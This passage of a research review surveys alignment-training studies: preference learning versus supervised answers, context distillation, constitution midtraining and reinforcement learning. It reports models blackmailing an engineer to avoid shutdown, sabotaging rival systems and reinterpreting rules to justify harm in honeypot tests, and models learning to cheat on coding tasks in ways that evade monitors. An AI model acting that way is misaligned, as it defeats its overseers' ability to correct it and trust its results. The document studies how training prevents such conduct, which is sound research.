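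One experiment used instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One set of models was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. For most starting models, this gave a win rate more than ten points higher than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage procedure. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the DPO stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

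The same model judged the training pairs and the final comparison on 805 new instructions, which favored the preference stage. A simulation with 100 possible answers shows how that stage could still lose. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. A student that imitated the teacher ended up with a better average than one that learned from comparisons of its own answers, because those comparisons contained hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. The 2022 supervised stage was meant to solve this exploration problem, and in the simulation, good supervised answers solved it so well that the preference stage had little to add.

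Sharma and colleagues do not extend the result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so their preferences can reflect a higher standard than their writing. For a language model, reading two answers and choosing may take more computation than writing one.

Sharma and colleagues' explanation does not fit Constitutional AI well. The models that judged the 2022 harmlessness comparisons were no stronger than the one that wrote the revisions, so the second stage should have added little, but it added a lot. One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning runs used about 965,000 additional prompts and kept sampling from the improving model, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Another is that Sharma and colleagues measured how well models follow instructions, and they acknowledge that AI feedback may be an inexpensive way to instill safe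 behavior. A clumsy refusal is also probably easier to recognize than to avoid writing, so a judge of equal strength can still help.

The Reflect-Reasoning results are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning helped Tulu-3-8B even when the judge was the original Tulu-3-8B. The judge therefore need not be stronger than the model that wrote the supervised data, at least when the goal is to follow written principles. Sharma and colleagues' result is still a good reason to spend money on the revisions first, and to compare any reinforcement learning run with a model trained on the best supervised answers available.

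## Generalization to new situations and persistence through reinforcement learning

Improving the supervised answers is worthwhile only if the effect extends beyond the training prompts and lasts through later training. The SFT loss doesn't constrain what the model does on other prompts. A model trained to refuse requests for help getting into a neighbor's wifi could fit the training data by learning only to recognize questions about hacking, or by learning to weigh the harm to other people.

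### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in the honeypot evaluations by training it on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that each gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They sampled the model's responses, used a judge model to discard every transcript in which it took the unethical option, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. Every training transcript showed an assistant declining an unethical option almost the same as those in the evaluations, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the preference model's score instead of the judge model worked even worse.

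The researchers then used context distillation, adding a short instruction to the system prompt when sampling the model's answers and removing it before training. The best instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. After the same filtering, training on these answers cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when the researchers limited some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the drop to 3% did not come from having more examples.

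Kutasov and colleagues say in a shorter account of the work that they rewrote these answers. The longer account instead describes sampling them and includes the added instructions, so the result is probably evidence for context distillation rather than for revising drafts.

Two printed answers show what the instruction changed. Without it, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system and rules it out in one sentence, mostly citing integrity and unpredictable risk. With it, an AI that handles security for donor materials lists its obligations, works out that changing performance data would be falsifying records, and decides to object to an unfair metric through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but the second explains its reasoning at more length. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples of admirable reasoning than from examples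 of good conduct alone.

That conclusion is plausible, but besides changing the reasoning, the added instruction named the values that the tests measure, such as opposition to deception and deference to human decisions. The experiment had no control in which the model reasoned at equal length about something unrelated to ethics.

The filtered answers may also have taught the model little because it already answered that way most of the time. By Lee and colleagues' formula from the previous section, training a model to give only the answers that the filter accepts requires a change of at least $-\ln \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of its usual answers that the filter accepts. If Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 78% of the training honeypots, as it did in the tests, that minimum is only 0.25 nats, in transcripts that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Most of the training signal would then have concerned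 details of wording unrelated to the temptation.

Another instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, fits this explanation. According to Kutasov and colleagues, placing it before well-behaved answers *during training* lowers the misalignment rate further, because the instruction makes misbehavior more likely. If the model would misbehave 80% of the time under that instruction, a good answer requires a change of 1.6 nats, over six times as much.

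### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The difficult-advice dataset, in which users bring their own ethical dilemmas to Claude, matched the 85-million-token honeypot set with only 3 million tokens.

The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on honeypots had improved honeypot scores but not scores on that assessment. A developer who trains on scenarios like the test therefore loses a way to detect the problem without fixing it. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the synthetic honeypots. It almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

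The comparison doesn't show that advice is a better subject than honeypots, because the answers also differed in quality. Most of the advice answers' effect came from Claude's final rewrite, a step the honeypot answers didn't go through. A honeypot set with rewritten answers might need far fewer than 85 million tokens, though it would still resemble the test.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar setting, they think, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of the good behavior learned in safety training apparently depended on the name.

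After training on advice conversations, the model reasoned differently in the blackmail scenario. In one run, it considered five responses to its planned shutdown, including blackmail and spreading gossip about the engineer. It rejected both and accepted the shutdown because the company's leadership had approved it. None of the training conversations had put the model in that position.

### Side effects on other values

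Broad generalization can also change behavior the developer did not intend to change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). For each value, they generated 5,000 prompts, sampled answers that followed the value, and fine-tuned pretrained models on the answers that passed a filter. They then gave each model scenarios in which two values conflicted.

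Their measure is the share of the remaining gap that training closes. Let $a$ be how often the model acts on some other value before training and $a'$ how often it does so afterwards. If the rate rises,

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}.$$

For example, if training a model to be patient raised its rate of honest choices from 60% to 80%, $G$ would be 0.5. When the rate falls, the divisor is $a$, so the worst possible score is −1.

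The researchers tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely correlated with the scores (0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations when it followed or violated each value was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but the best possible prediction of this type would have reached about 0.89. Reading a constitution therefore gives a developer little idea of how training on one principle will affect the others.

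### Correcting harmful examples instead of deleting them

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) asked whether developers who find harmful answers in the training data should delete or rewrite them.

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. In some runs, Epifano deleted a random quarter or half of the harmful examples. In others, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rewrote the same answers to be accurate and about as long. All runs took the same number of training steps. The models then answered 56 open-ended questions 20 times each, and a judge model marked the misaligned answers.

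| Harmful examples | Harmful share of the training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter rewritten | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half rewritten | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the harmful examples left a smaller harmful share than rewriting a quarter of them, but the model trained after deletion gave more misaligned answers, so the harmful share can't explain the result. After deletion, every remaining medical example still teaches the model to give bad advice, while rewriting provides medical examples in which the assistant behaves well.

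The content of the replacements also seems to matter. When Epifano had 10% of the harmful answers paraphrased with their bad advice intact, the misaligned share was 29.6%, no better than leaving them alone. The share was 23.1% when Epifano deleted a quarter of the harmful examples and added correct answers to new medical questions, so part of the benefit comes from any good medical data. Correcting answers to the original questions seems to add a few more points, but that difference was clear in only one of two sets of runs.

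Training on correct answers also repaired models that had already learned the bad advice. After 107 more training steps on corrected answers, the misaligned share fell from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% after the same number of steps on ordinary chat. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, at 2.5%.

Rewriting also beat deletion with a second model and with bad financial advice. But the main experiments used a very small add-on module trained on one layer of the model, with three runs per condition, and the ranking of the methods might differ in full fine-tuning.

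The result supports revising a bad draft in a critique-and-revision loop instead of discarding its prompt. The support is indirect because Epifano's models always trained on the harmful answers that remained, whereas the loop never puts harmful drafts in the training set.

### Where reasons seem to matter

Epifano also tested an instruction meant to make the corrections safer. After deleting a quarter of the harmful examples, Epifano added answers to Stack Exchange questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The rewriter received either a neutral instruction or one to write as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm. The careful version lowered the misaligned share by only 0.85 points more than the neutral one, with a confidence interval from 1.9 points better to 0.2 points worse.

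This does not necessarily contradict Kutasov and colleagues, whose added instruction made a large difference. A question about a bicycle chain gives a careful assistant little to reason about, so the two sets of answers may have been much alike. An answer can also sound careful without explaining why one action is better than another.

The two studies also started from different problems. Epifano's rewrites replaced bad advice with good advice, so each one showed the model a different action. Claude Sonnet 4 already chose the good action in most honeypots, and more examples of it taught the model little. Examples of correct conduct may be enough when the alternative is data showing the wrong conduct, and reasons may help most when a model usually behaves well but doesn't extend that behavior to new settings. Testing this would require training on the same decisions with and without reasons,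 at equal length, in both situations.

### How earlier documents change what the same data teaches

A developer can also give the reasons before fine-tuning begins. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents that discuss its constitution, then fine-tunes it on conversations. The documents resemble ordinary pretraining text and aren't formatted as conversations. Training on them is called "midtraining" because it happens between pretraining and fine-tuning.

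Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. They wrote two constitutions that recommended the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different constitution, and then trained both on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The model trained on the affordability constitution then favored affordable options in subjects such as art and transportation, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

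Bayes' rule offers a rough way to understand this. Let $D$ be the fine-tuning data and let $A$ and $B$ be two motives that could explain it. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The cheese conversations are about equally likely under either motive, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 and the conversations can't distinguish the two motives. The documents change the second ratio, which gives the odds of the two motives before training on the conversations. The analogy also predicts when the method should fail, although training a network is not literally Bayesian inference.

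Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypot tests in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. Their fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misalignment rate | Qwen3-32B misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

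With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a given misalignment rate. This advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. On Qwen3-32B, the largest sets of conversations with written reasoning brought the rate close to zero without any documents, so the test could not show a further benefit from adding them.

Li and colleagues also compared constitutions that contained the same five rules, with and without explanations. One added the values behind each rule, while another of similar length added more detailed subrules. Both additions improved behavior over the bare rules, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

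Khursheed and colleagues got a different result with gpt-oss-20b. They wrote three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from loyalty to America. The three models differed little in harmfulness, honesty or their tendency to argue around their rules after later training. This may reflect the particular reason chosen more than the effect of giving reasons in general. "Do not help people cause harm, because it damages trust in American AI" is a weaker explanation than one about the harm itself. They also did only one training run per constitution.

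Anthropic uses the same kind of documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values. Models trained on the conversations recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

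### A few conflicting examples

Bayes' rule suggests that documents should lose their influence once the fine-tuning data clearly favors another motive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented shipping business in which an AI assigned crews to voyages. The AI could either follow a charter that spread work fairly or choose the cheapest crew.

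Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

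They also repeated Li and colleagues' honeypot experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and largely confirmed the main result, with a misalignment rate of 6% after training on the documents and good conversations. When 2% of the conversations were reversed to oppose the constitution, the rate rose to 31%, still well below the 65% without documents. When 20% were reversed, the model did no better than the untrained model. The cheese result was less reliable. In 12 tests across six models, the documents clearly changed what the models learned from fine-tuning in six tests, marginally in one and not detectably in five.

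This matters for model-written training data, which always contains some errors. A revising model's errors are probably less consistent than Baines and colleagues' conflicting examples, which all pointed toward the same rival motive. But if the reviser repeatedly makes the same mistake, such as choosing the convenient option over the principled one, even a small share of examples with that mistake could teach the motive behind it.

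The documents also did not fully replace demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. Removing worked examples of those two rules from the documents made the gains even smaller. A developer who wants a model to follow a principle reliably should therefore include answers that apply it in the fine-tuning data.

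### Reinforcement learning that supports or ignores the principles

Commercial models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after SFT, and most of it rewards skills such as math and coding. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their gains would last by carrying four versions of a small Claude model through the same reinforcement learning:

- **Baseline:** SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly ordinary tasks.
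- **Documents:** training on constitution documents, then the same SFT.
- **Documents and harmlessness:** constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
- **Documents and values:** constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

The versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning, both in avoiding bad behavior and in showing actively good behavior. However, three of the four versions had trained on documents and none had high-quality SFT alone, so the experiment can't show whether the gains from revised answers would have lasted by themselves. The reinforcement learning environments also targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded the same behavior that the earlier training had taught.

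Varied environments helped too. In a separate test, the researchers added tool definitions and more complicated system prompts to simple conversations about harmful requests. The model's honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though it never needed the tools.

OpenAI tested a less favorable case in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). It trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behaved well, and another on scenarios in which they behaved badly. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The two models differed in the expected direction on questions that resembled the training scenarios. They mostly scored alike on chat tests, and on agent tests they did not differ clearly from each other or from a model trained on neither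 set.

This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because the two experiments differed in almost every way. OpenAI's documents told stories about AIs instead of explaining a constitution, and its later training neither demonstrated nor rewarded the behavior they described. Baines and colleagues found a similar loss when rewards could not distinguish following the charter from choosing the lowest price. The effect of their documents was about a quarter as large after reinforcement learning without written reasoning as after SFT on the same kind of task. When the researchers let the model reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

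Reinforcement learning that directly rewards good traits may make them last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered a model's score on a misalignment test by 0.08 if the model had first had this training, compared with 0.36 if it had not. The comparison had no control with an equal amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of the effect might come from long reinforcement learning of any kind.

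### Reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the principles

Rewards can also favor conduct that the constitution forbids, often by accident. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) provides rare evidence about fine-tuning on supervised answers without document training. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on demonstrations of honest persuasion, written with GPT-5.4-mini for 200 cases, then rewarded the models only for successful persuasion on 921 other cases. The benefit of the demonstrations faded as the reward training continued, but the models still behaved somewhat better than models that had not been trained on the demonstrations.

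Khursheed and colleagues created a sharper conflict in the experiment described earlier. They first taught gpt-oss-20b its constitution through documents, then context distillation, then reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following it. They later rewarded the model for harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form.

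After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests in a held-out test rose from 8% to 82%. The constitution-trained models reached 60% by then and about the same rate as the original by step 120. They still reached 65% when the judge kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts. The delay was about as long for a version trained without the rule against harm, so learning that rule did not cause it. Putting the constitution back in the prompt afterwards did not restore the refusals.

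A second experiment rewarded the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one held-out coding test rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. On another coding test, automated monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' cheats than of the original model's, apparently because they cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to detect.

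Some effects of the earlier training persisted in behavior that the new rewards did not target. After the coding run, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the coding ones. After the run that rewarded harmful answers, their rate of lying barely rose, while the original model's increased. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found lasting effects because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behavior.

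Changing what a model says about cheating is not enough to control what it learns from cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in a task as helpful to developers. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. The model expressed the belief, even under hostile questioning, but after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning prevented this broader misalignment. The documents seem able to create a new association but not to break the model's existing one between cheating and bad character.

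Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its environments reward cheating. They propose making the rewards consistent with the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues tried an easier fix, devoting about a quarter of each coding run to single-turn questions scored against the constitution, some of them about not gaming a metric. The models still cheated on the held-out coding tasks as much as before, which suggests that the rewards may have to match the constitution closely.
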